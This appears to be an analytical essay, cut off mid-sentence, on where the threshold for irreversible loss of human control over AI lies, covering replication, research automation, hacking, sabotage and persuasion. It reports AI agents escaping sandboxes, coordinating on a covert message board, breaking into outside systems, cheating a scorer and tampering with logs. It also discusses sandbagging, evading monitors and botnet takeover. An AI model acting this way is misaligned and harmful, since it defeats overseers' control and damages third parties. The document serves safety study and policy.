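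Self-replication isn't necessary for loss of control either. AI systems that administer most of the world's data centres could lock people out without copying themselves. People could also lose control gradually, without any replication, if they keep the systems running because they have come to depend on them. A safety threshold based only on replication would miss both cases. Anthropic and OpenAI have stopped using replication as a trigger for safeguards in their frameworks, although the measured ability of AI systems to replicate has risen steeply.

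The best argument for keeping the line is that a population people cannot remove has time to improve. According to Kinniment and colleagues, the copies might use that time to earn money, increase their numbers, run faster, build better programs around themselves, fine-tune their own weights, and perhaps train more advanced successors. A population that was harmless when it escaped might cross the unrecoverable threshold years later, when people could no longer prevent it by switching the system off.

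Some of this improvement would require no research, because a population could download a newer model of the same size and become more capable on the same machines. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.5-35B never completed a copy in 25 runs, while its successor, Qwen3.6-35B, which has the same number of parameters, succeeded in four of 31. Some of Palisade's agents chose to download a model from Hugging Face instead of copying the one they had. Defenders would get better models too, and could run larger ones, so it is unclear whether the population would gain on them. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to make systems harder to infect but also to prepare for replicators that are "here to stay".

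If developers stopped releasing better open-weight models, the population would lose this source of upgrades and have to improve itself on scattered, mostly poor hardware. How dangerous it became would then depend largely on how well its members could do AI research.

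## Candidate two: AI systems that automate AI research

AI research automation means that AI systems do the work of the researchers and engineers who build AI. Unlike an escaped population, AI systems inside a frontier company can do this work in the company's data centres, with its code and data and its managers' encouragement.

Many researchers now consider automating AI research the most important capability to watch, because it could take models past every other dangerous level before anyone has tested for them. Suppose a company tests its models every three months. If progress sped up tenfold, models would advance between tests by as much as they used to in two and a half years, and they could go from well below a safety threshold at one test to far past it at the next. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) call research automation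 a "natural deadline" for having safeguards ready, and note that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. Anthropic and OpenAI both include it among their safety thresholds.

Faster progress would also make it harder to learn from each generation of models in time to handle the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that larger jumps between releases would leave society no chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems. A single misaligned system could also corrupt all the systems it helped build.

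*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's computers could run enough AI systems to do the work of 20 million human researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Frontier companies employ thousands. The paper divides the roughly ten trillion tokens those computers can generate each day by the 500,000 or so that models used, on a benchmark of AI research tasks, for what it counts as a researcher's working day. But the calculation assumes that AI systems as good as human experts will cost no more to run than today's models, and the first ones may cost far more.

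### The feedback loop

A sudden increase in the workforce would speed up progress, but progress would not necessarily keep accelerating. It could, because better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, which improve the software further. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the contest in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine a computer that runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two months and two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the computer can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. If it takes six, they need three months, and progress is slowing down. If it takes four, they need two months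 again, and the pace stays the same.

The general version uses a number r, the returns to research effort. Each time the total amount of research ever done doubles, software quality doubles r times. To double quality once, total research must therefore grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. If AI does all the research, the workforce has meanwhile doubled too, which halves the time. Each doubling therefore takes

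2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last.

If r is 1.2, the factor is 0.89. A first doubling of six months leads to a second of 5.3 months and a third of 4.8, and the infinite series adds up to about 55 months. Taken literally, this means software would improve without limit in under five years. If r is 0.8, the factor is 1.19, so the second doubling takes 7.1 months and the third 8.5. At exactly 1, every doubling takes six months. An r of 1 therefore separates progress that speeds up from progress that slows down, much as criticality in a nuclear reactor separates a reaction that grows from one that dies out.

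| Doublings of software quality | Months needed if r = 0.8 | If r = 1 | If r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 13 | 12 | 11 |
| 5 | 44 | 30 | 24 |
| 10 | 148 | 60 | 38 |

The early rows are a problem for anyone who hopes to wait and see whether progress slows or accelerates. After two doublings, the two cases are less than two months apart, and the ordinary irregularity of model releases could easily hide that gap. By the tenth doubling they are nine years apart, but by then the software is a thousand times better than when people began watching.

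Progress accelerates much sooner when r is higher. In an example from Chan and colleagues, r is about 1.4 and the first doubling takes four and a half months. They also assume that doubling the workforce more than doubles the rate of progress, so each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times faster than today.

As software approaches the best that a given set of chips can do, r must fall below 1 and eventually to zero. Eth and Davidson see no reason for that limit to lie just above human ability, so they think software could improve a great deal first.

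### Estimates on both sides of 1

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the work, because human researchers have been doing it for years. They divide the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that software improvements have raised the amount of work AI can do on a given computer about 2.5-fold a year, while frontier companies' staff has grown about 2.4-fold. In logarithms, which count doublings, this gives

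r = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

If staff had grown 2.6-fold a year, r would be below 1. But published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten, so the true figures are very uncertain.

Earlier estimates come from other kinds of software. Erdil and colleagues (2024) studied chess programs, and Davidson and Houlden (2025) studied image recognition. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) covers image recognition, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

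| Source | Software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Eth and Davidson used several such figures, allowed for improvements that the data miss, and made a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because the number of chips stays fixed in their scenario. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) called the evidence inconclusive but said developers should prepare for the possibility that r is high enough.

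Only the language-model range lies wholly above 1, and it rests on weak data. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of published papers on language processing. But language models also depend on ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a design feature that owes much to work on image recognition. The count misses the effort behind those ideas, but adding every paper from neighbouring fields would include many that contributed nothing to language models.

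This uncertainty is worse for a regulator than uncertainty about most quantities, because with a range from 0.5 to 2, nobody can tell whether full automation of AI research is a tipping point at all. If r were known to be 2, full automation would be an obvious place to put a safety line, and the remaining question would be how close models were to it. If r were known to be 0.5, automation would bring a burst of progress that faded, and a regulator might reasonably worry more about something else. Whether a tipping point exists may also depend on the date. r falls as researchers use up the available improvements, so Eth and Davidson argue that a runaway is more likely if full automation comes soon.

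The single number r also combines two kinds of improvement. In the simple model, enough first-year computer science students would outdo the best AI researcher, which is hard to believe. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, meaning how much work AI does per chip, from capability, meaning the share of research tasks it can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, while improving only capability spreads the same computers over more tasks. Runaway progress requires the returns on both to exceed 1.

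The returns on capability look comfortably high, at 3.45. Tadepalli bases this figure on METR's time horizons and the distribution of METR's task lengths, calculating that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the research work that still needs people. Efficiency, at 1.07, is the more likely obstacle. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations that allowed for uncertainty in every input, and 49 per cent of them produced runaway progress. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because the simulations show only how uncertain the published evidence leaves the question.

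In this model, knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether research automation leads to a runaway. Knowing the exact growth rate of time horizons, the field's best-known capability trend, would remove almost none, because capability grows fast enough in most of the simulations anyway.

### Scarce computing power

The formula treats research as thinking, but AI research also requires experiments, which need chips. If millions of automated researchers share the computers that a few thousand people use now, most of them may have to wait to run their experiments. Tadepalli's model doesn't include this limit.

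The historical estimates of r can't settle the matter, because companies were buying far more computing power during the years they cover. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra chips. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. A field with a fixed number of chips might find fewer improvements of that kind.

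Ho and Whitfill put a rough number on the objection. They guess that frontier companies spend two thirds of their research money on computing power and one third on people. Under a standard economic formula, doubling the researchers without adding chips would produce only about a quarter more research. This divides r by three. Their central estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and even the top of the range falls from 3.21 to barely above 1.

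That is an intermediate case, and the outcome could be better or worse. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, measured how easily extra thinking can replace computing power in AI research. In their baseline model the two replace each other well, so progress could keep accelerating on existing chips. In a second model, which assumes that experiments must grow along with the largest models, extra researchers are almost useless without extra chips. If the second model is right, the feedback loop fails however large r is.

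So much depends on whether researchers can use small experiments to predict what will work in large models. Eth and Davidson think they often can. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Improving prompts and the programs around a model takes few chips, and a vast supply of careful automated researchers could catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop it once the result is clear. More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. But Chan and colleagues point out that the same efficiency lets companies train bigger models, and if experiments have to grow with those models, they will need as much computing power as before.

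In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, made claims that support both sides. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capability, and that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with less computing power than outsiders assumed, so software alone can evidently achieve a lot. But he also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, as one would expect if researchers need many experiments to find those algorithms. Ho and Whitfill suggest a direct test in which a company gives researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compares how much they discover, though only organisations with a great many chips could run it at the relevant scale.

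Training time is a separate constraint, because frontier training runs can last three months or more. In the example where r is 1.2, the seventh doubling would take three months. After that, progress could speed up further only if training runs became shorter or researchers found ways to improve a model without retraining it. Eth and Davidson expect both to happen. For example, if training became 30 times more efficient, a company could cut each run to a third of its length and still train a model with ten times as much effective computing power.

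Ord shows that growth can approach infinity in a finite time only if the time between one AI system and its successor shrinks towards zero. If that time has a minimum, growth can still be faster than exponential for as long as each new system brings a larger proportional gain than the last. Ord's result makes the most extreme growth curves less likely, but a very large finite improvement could still cross the unrecoverable threshold.

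### Whether AI is speeding up research yet

AI now does much of the work at the companies that build it. Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent.

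These figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how fast the field advances. If researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments, they can hand over all their programming to AI and still make progress at nearly the old rate. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive on average. Anthropic calculated that this less than doubled the overall rate of progress, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt used the same fourfold figure to calculate an overall speed-up of about 1.75 times. Both calculations are uncertain because the fourfold figure came from an informal poll with 130 replies.

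By October 2026, Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

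A few weeks later the head of the lab, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account in an interview, calling recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). The two statements may be compatible, because AI assistance could be keeping the trend steady as research gets harder, or its effect could have appeared since the earlier data. But the October report deserves more weight for the period it covers, because it is based on measurements rather than an executive's judgement.

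METR's time horizons have been growing faster than they used to, but this does not show that automating AI research caused the change. Epoch AI found that the acceleration in its data coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem before answering. Progress was two to three times faster among these models than among others. That looks like the effect of a new method, introduced when AI was doing far less of the research than it does now. On the one measure that showed no acceleration, models had no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, and companies had not trained them for these conditions.

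METR also found in November that models usually match or beat skilled people on its coding and optimisation tasks. Its staff thought poorly of the evaluations that models designed, which suggests that choosing what to work on is harder to automate. Chan and colleagues judge that AI has not yet raised productivity enough to start a runaway but is probably getting close. Given the disagreement over r and experiments, that threshold could be one generation of models away, or it could be unreachable on present hardware however much research is automated.

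### Speed-up, runaway and loss of control

A speed-up in AI research, a self-sustaining speed-up and a loss of human control are different things, though discussions of research automation often treat each as following from the one before. AI speeds up research if progress is faster with its help than without it, which can happen at any value of r. The speed-up is self-sustaining only if progress keeps accelerating with no additional chips or people.

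A speed-up can be dangerous even if it doesn't sustain itself. Eth and Davidson calculate what happens if software quality doubles in the first month after full automation but r is only 0.7. Each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last. Software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year, starting from systems that can already do all AI research. If the unrecoverable threshold lies within that range, the systems would cross it despite the slowdown.

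Self-sustaining progress could also leave people in control, at least for a time. With r at 1.2 and a first doubling of six months, the first year would feel much like the present, and a government monitoring the process could use that year to halt it. Clymer and colleagues distinguish the stages with two thresholds. A company crosses the first when giving up its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. The second, which they think may never arrive, comes when AI agents could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with little computing power and the help of only a handful of people.

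Automation can weaken control even if progress does not speed up. People who no longer do the research lose the chance to notice faults, and in time the expertise to recognise them. Chan and colleagues' account of the intrusion into Hugging Face illustrates the difficulty. OpenAI had assigned about 1,200 agents to work in isolation from one another, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to alter the records of what they had done. A company that automated its research would depend on such records to check whether its AI systems were building what it had asked for.

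## Candidates three to five: hacking, hidden sabotage and persuasion

The agents that tried to alter OpenAI's records had also broken into computers. An AI system that hacks well enough might seize the machines people would need to stop it. A system that people already trust might do lasting damage without hacking anything. Some researchers also worry that AI systems could persuade people to give up control.

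### Autonomous hacking

People would rely on computers to notice that an AI system was out of control, to warn one another and to switch it off. In the example of the 1,000 data centres, the danger came from access that people had granted, but a model that can break into well-defended systems could take that access for itself. Hacking would also give a self-copying system much of what it needs, such as computers, money and the weights of closed models.

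According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models*, OpenAI rates a model "critical" for hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws across many well-defended real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI promised to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In July 2026, several safety experts told Nolan that OpenAI's models appeared to have reached that level during what should have been a sealed test.

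### The July 2026 incidents

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult problems in which an agent must break into software to retrieve a hidden answer. Each agent works in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the isolation failed. The sandboxes had access to a shared service for installing software, and agents discovered they could use it to leave one another messages. The earliest message dates from 12 May, during training. By late May, agents had also reached the internet through the service, and an OpenAI team had noticed signs of both the messages and the internet access.

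On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents brought the service down. The people who responded did not know about the message board. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

They used it to look for answers to the test. On 10 July, one agent found Hugging Face login details that users had left exposed, and by 12 July agents had administrator access to several of the company's computer clusters. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own network and could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised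 an alert on 19 July, 11 days after the agents had regained internet access, and OpenAI linked the activity to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' conduct over six days on OpenAI's premises, on behalf of METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research. According to Greenblatt, within four hours the roughly 1,200 agents had a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task, and they then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. As part of this, they tried to tamper with logs. The agents had read online that the scorer checks how an agent finds its answer, but OpenAI's version had no such check, so this improved no scores. The investigation covered events only up to 13 July, so it leaves out most of the second intrusion into OpenAI's network.

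OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) identifies six runs in which Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left the connection open, so they reached those systems without breaking out of the test environment.

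The three models involved behaved differently when they found signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were genuine, but then concluded again that everything was simulated. Its malicious software ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. Veiga (2026) reports in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* that Meta disclosed a similar case in August.

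People lost control of OpenAI's agents for days, then regained it. OpenAI stopped the tests and quarantined the weights of the main model involved, and Hugging Face contained the intrusion.

The recovery shows that people could take back control from agents that were not trying to keep it. The agents were trying to pass a test, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) points out that the models in both companies' incidents seem to have stayed focused on their assigned tasks rather than pursuing independent goals. Agents with the same skills and a different aim might have used those 11 days to make themselves harder to remove, and nobody knows whether people could still have regained control. The recovery therefore doesn't establish that the models of July 2026 were below the unrecoverable threshold.

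The incident is better evidence about the defences than about the threshold. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI found that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding program that ChatGPT customers get.

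### What Bengio and Amodei concluded

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, called the incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control of AI (Bengio (2026), in *AI Is at a Turning Point*). He explains that companies train agents by trial and error, strengthening whatever behaviour earns a reward, and that the finished system behaves as if it were still pursuing rewards. Larger models that have trained for longer are better at finding ways to get rewards, including ways their developers never intended. Staying in operation and gaining control of their surroundings are useful steps towards almost any goal. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio therefore expects that such behaviour could grow more severe as capability rises, unless companies change the principles of their training.

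Bengio presents this as a set of hypotheses. OpenAI has some supporting data, since complex cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Anthropic has a little evidence against them, because the newest of its three models behaved best. The company warns against reading much into this, and six runs across three different tests are weak evidence of any trend. Both results could be explained if behaviour depends more on how a company trains a model than on how capable the model is.

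Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can inspect its workings, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Careful training would make AI systems less likely to cause a loss of control, but it would not move the unrecoverable threshold, which concerns what they could do. Better inspection could move the threshold, because people who see an attempt coming have more chance of stopping it.

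In September 2026, Amodei gave one of the few dated warnings about where a dangerous level might lie. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he worried that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The swarm might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His estimate would place the danger between March and September 2027.

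Amodei describes this as a worry and gives no calculation for the dates. On Apollo Research's scale, $100 billion to $900 billion of damage scores between 75 and 81, well below the extinction scenarios and within the range that people could contain. Whether the loss would be permanent depends on how "persistent" the botnet is. If people could clear it out within a year, the loss would be very expensive but recoverable.

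The main objection to hacking as the decisive capability is that breaking into a computer is easier than keeping control of it. The owner can unplug it, wipe it and rebuild it, and a botnet covering the whole internet would provoke owners everywhere into doing so. Defenders can also use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. But owners can respond only to intrusions they know about, and in the Anthropic cases at least two organisations did not know about theirs. Rebuilding would also be far harder if the hijacked machines ran the power supply and the networks that engineers use to coordinate repairs. Hacking therefore looks most dangerous when combined with concealment, or in a world that has few ways to function without its computers.

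### Hidden sabotage by trusted models

A model that a company trusts with its research could do damage without breaking into any system. It might write the code that trains the next model, run the tests that check whether that model is safe, and review other AI systems' work. If it were misaligned, it could weaken a test, leave a flaw in a security system, or influence the training of its successors so that they shared its goals. By the time people discovered the problem, much more capable systems might depend on the corrupted work, and there might be no untainted AI system left to help repair it.

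Anthropic's safety line for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" addresses this danger. It covers models that people rely on heavily, that have broad access to sensitive systems, and that can act alone and hide their actions well enough to do serious harm with that access. Suppose a company uses one copy of a model to answer customers' questions and another to maintain the software that monitors all its AI agents. The two copies have the same abilities, but only the second could commit this kind of sabotage. The company could therefore cross the line by giving an existing model a more important job, and go back below it by taking that job away.

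This makes the line a better match for the unrecoverable threshold, which also depends on what people have handed over to AI. It also makes the line harder to monitor, because someone has to track the AI's permissions as well as test its capabilities. Tracking permissions matters more as companies hand more of their research to AI.

How much skill a saboteur would need depends on how likely people are to catch it. Suppose a plan takes 20 separate acts, and people detect each act with probability q, independently of the rest. The chance that they detect none of them is

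(1 − q)²⁰

If q is 1 per cent, the model goes undetected about 82 per cent of the time, and if q is 10 per cent, about 12 per cent of the time. A company that improved its monitoring enough to raise q from 1 to 10 per cent would make the same model far less dangerous. But a plan that needed only one act would still succeed nine times out of ten.

The July incident provides some evidence of the relevant behaviour. Agents tried to tamper with logs and gained access to credentials for a monitoring tool. Professor Yoshua Bengio said in his speech at the UN Security Council that they also altered their answers to hide their cheating. OpenAI's agents were also working on the company's own infrastructure, although only as test subjects.

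In other ways they were poor saboteurs, because they wrote down what they were doing in plain language and crashed the service that carried their messages. Some agents refused to join in. OpenAI quotes one that called the activity on the message board "clearly unethical", and others acted to stop the transfer of private data. A secret plan involving many copies of a model would fail if one copy told people about it, so such dissent is a real protection. Sceptics can also point out that in its incidents Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, which deliberate long-term sabotage would require.

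Both points are reassuring about the models of mid-2026, but less so about their supervision. The message board was poorly concealed, yet it existed for nearly two months before OpenAI erased it in a rebuild, and the people who did so did not know what it was. Sabotage also does not have to be deliberate. An agent that has learned to cheat on difficult tasks could cheat when asked to check another model's safety, giving its developers false assurance even if it had no plan against them.

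One of the investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. More capable agents might leave fewer traces, so if hidden sabotage is the route to an irreversible loss of control, seeing no further incidents would be weak evidence of safety.

### Persuasion at scale

People control AI systems, so an AI system could remove that control by changing what people want. It might persuade engineers to grant it access, politicians to leave it running, or a large part of the public to defend it. Veiga mentions manipulating governments into conflict as one of the routes to catastrophe that experts have envisioned. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that Bengio counts the manipulation of human behaviour among the threats from autonomous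 agents. Unlike a human persuader, an AI system can talk to millions of people at once and adapt what it tells each of them.

Ordinary training lays some of the groundwork for persuasion. Companies reward models for answers that people approve of, and people often prefer flattery to the truth. Bengio argues that models therefore tend to confirm and amplify users' false beliefs and strong emotions, sometimes with tragic results. Users can also become attached enough to a model to make a company bring it back after withdrawing it, as happened with GPT-4o.

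These cases fall far short of a loss of control. Flattery reinforces what people already think, while an AI system seeking power would have to persuade many people of something against their interests, and keep them persuaded while other people and AI systems argued the opposite. Researchers typically measure how far a conversation shifts someone's stated opinion, which is weak evidence of whether an AI system could persuade an official to hand over a password. Apollo's review found only one sufficiently concrete scenario that centred on manipulation, and it was among those that people could contain.

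Approaching more people also raises the risk of exposure. Suppose an AI system asks 1,000 people with access to important systems for help and persuades 1 per cent of them. It gains ten helpers, but 990 other people have heard the request. If even one in 100 of them reports it, the authorities receive about ten reports. Mass persuasion is therefore easier for an AI system whose aims look harmless, while secret persuasion works better on a few carefully chosen people.

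In July, OpenAI's agents barely tried to manipulate people. One proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, and another rejected the idea as social engineering, which means deceiving people to get into a system. The agents had more success persuading one another. One had reasoned that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The second agent had no authority to approve anything. OpenAI concluded that its agents were not discerning enough about whom they collaborated with. If AI agents come to run much of the economy, an AI system may gain more by persuading them than by persuading people. That could also make a coordinated takeover possible sooner.

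### When all abilities are needed, and when one is enough

According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, loss of control would require several capabilities together. The report judged in February that current systems showed early signs of some of them, but not at the necessary levels. Where the threshold lies depends heavily on whether loss of control does require several capabilities together.

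Suppose hacking reaches a dangerous level in the third generation of models from now, concealment in the fifth and persuasion in the eighth. If a permanent loss of control requires all of them, it becomes possible only in the eighth generation, when the last arrives. If any one is enough, it becomes possible in the third. In symbols, where a, b and c are the generations in which the abilities arrive, the threshold is

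max(a, b, c) if all are needed, and min(a, b, c) if any one is enough.

Mixtures are possible too. If an AI system needs hacking plus either concealment or persuasion, the threshold is in the fifth generation.

If each of the three abilities has a 20 per cent chance of arriving within a year, independently of the others, the chance that all three arrive is 0.8 per cent and the chance that at least one does is about 49 per cent. But they are probably not independent, because a generally better model tends to be better at many things. If the three always arrived together, both chances would be 20 per cent. A regulator who multiplies small probabilities to show that a combination is remote may therefore underestimate how likely it is.

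If loss of control requires all the abilities, developers can stay below the threshold by holding back one, whichever is easiest to measure or withhold. If any one ability is enough, they have to keep every ability below its own dangerous level, including any that nobody has thought to test.

In the world of 2026, it seems more plausible that loss of control would require several abilities than just one, since each candidate has an obvious weakness that another would cover. A botnet has to survive attempts to remove it, and sabotage is useful only if something exploits the opening it creates. But this requirement offers less protection than it appears to, because agents can divide the work, so no single model needs every ability. In July, some of OpenAI's agents looked for flaws while others searched for credentials or handled communication. People can also make up for a missing ability,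 for instance by giving a model access that it could not have obtained by hacking. And if automated AI research quickly produced the remaining abilities, the first and last could arrive only a few months apart, so it would make little practical difference whether loss of control required one ability or all of them.

| Candidate | Claimed route to an irreversible loss | What people measure now | Who holds the view |
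|---|---|---|---|
| **Replication** | Copies spread faster than people can remove them, then improve. | Success at copying a model to another machine, up to 81 per cent on prepared targets | Kinniment and colleagues on the danger of uncontrolled copies; Anthropic and OpenAI no longer use it as a trigger |
| **Research automation** | Progress takes models past other dangerous levels before people can respond. | AI's share of research work, and estimates of how much it speeds up progress | Clymer and colleagues; Anthropic and OpenAI have safety lines for it |
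| **Hacking** | Agents seize the computers that people need in order to stop them. | Success on hacking tests, and conduct in incidents such as July's | Amodei on a takeover of the internet; OpenAI has a safety line for severe hacking ability |
| **Hidden sabotage** | Trusted models corrupt safety work or their successors before people notice. | Cheating and concealment in test records, along with models' access and how far people rely on them | Anthropic has a safety line for it |
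| **Persuasion** | People grant AI systems power, or refuse to take it back. | Mostly changes in people's stated opinions | Bengio lists manipulation as a threat, according to The Korea Times |

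## Turning an outcome into tasks and pass marks

After choosing an ability to watch, such as automating AI research, a developer still has to decide what a model must do, and how well, to warrant adding safeguards or stopping. Developers usually get from the feared outcome to a test in five steps, each of which introduces some error. They describe how the harm would come about, list the abilities it requires, pick tasks that stand in for those abilities, set a pass mark, and try to get the model's best performance.

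### From a feared outcome to a test

A threat model describes how harm would come about. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has one for research automation, in which new risks, including loss of control of the AI system itself, appear faster than the company's oversight can deal with them. A threat model leaves out any route to harm that nobody thought of. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 companies, and most scored near zero on commitments to look for risks not yet identified.

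Listing the required abilities narrows the question further. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has a threshold for AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now Anthropic assesses only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess than the other fields and could quickly lead to the dangers they pose. But these assessments could miss a model that was excellent at weapons research and mediocre at AI research.

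Testers can't give a model a year of a company's research as a test, so they use proxy tasks, which are shorter and have answers they can check, such as making a training program run faster. Uuk and colleagues judge such tests on three kinds of validity: whether a test measures the ability it is meant to, whether it covers all the parts of that ability, and whether the results hold outside the laboratory. The training-program task might do well on the first and badly on the second, because it doesn't require the model to decide which research is worth doing. Uuk and colleagues attribute the weak evidence about loss of control to immature testing methods, and warn against reading it as a sign that the risk is low.

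Small differences in the pass mark matter a great deal when tasks depend on one another. Suppose a research project has ten steps and fails if any step fails. A model that succeeds at 90 per cent of steps would finish about 35 per cent of projects. At 95 per cent it would finish about 60 per cent, and at 99 per cent about 90 per cent. A model that can go back and correct its mistakes would do better. The right pass mark therefore depends on how the steps fit together in real research, and testers lose that information when they split the work into separate tasks.

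Testers also have to draw out the model's best performance, or a dangerous model may look safe. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a commitment to do this in only seven of 12 company policies. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI plans to respond by finding a way of testing that overcomes it, or else by assuming a cautious upper bound on what the model can do.

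OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges that even an honest model's results are only a lower bound on its capabilities, since better tools may later enable it to do more. OpenAI has therefore treated some models as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but could not rule it out.

Research automation is an unusually favourable case for this last step. Criminals or hostile states might work harder than a developer's own testers to get dangerous help from a model, but Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) points out that nobody is likely to work much harder at automating AI research than the AI companies themselves. A company can therefore use its own progress as evidence, alongside tests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all defined at least one threshold by the pace of AI progress instead of a test score. Such thresholds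 avoid proxy tasks, but the evidence appears only once the company is using the models.

### Anthropic's doubled rate of progress

Anthropic considers its research threshold met in either of two cases, one of which is that its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning up to five times what those people cost. If they cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for $5 billion would qualify. Models that could do only 95 per cent of the work would not qualify under this test, even if they had already made research much faster.

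The other case covers that gap. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, and automated research must plausibly account for much of the difference. The normal rate means both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The trend must also look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

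Because progress multiplies, doubling its rate means squaring the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a company triples its computing power and also triples the efficiency of its algorithms in a year, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, it would make two years' progress in one:

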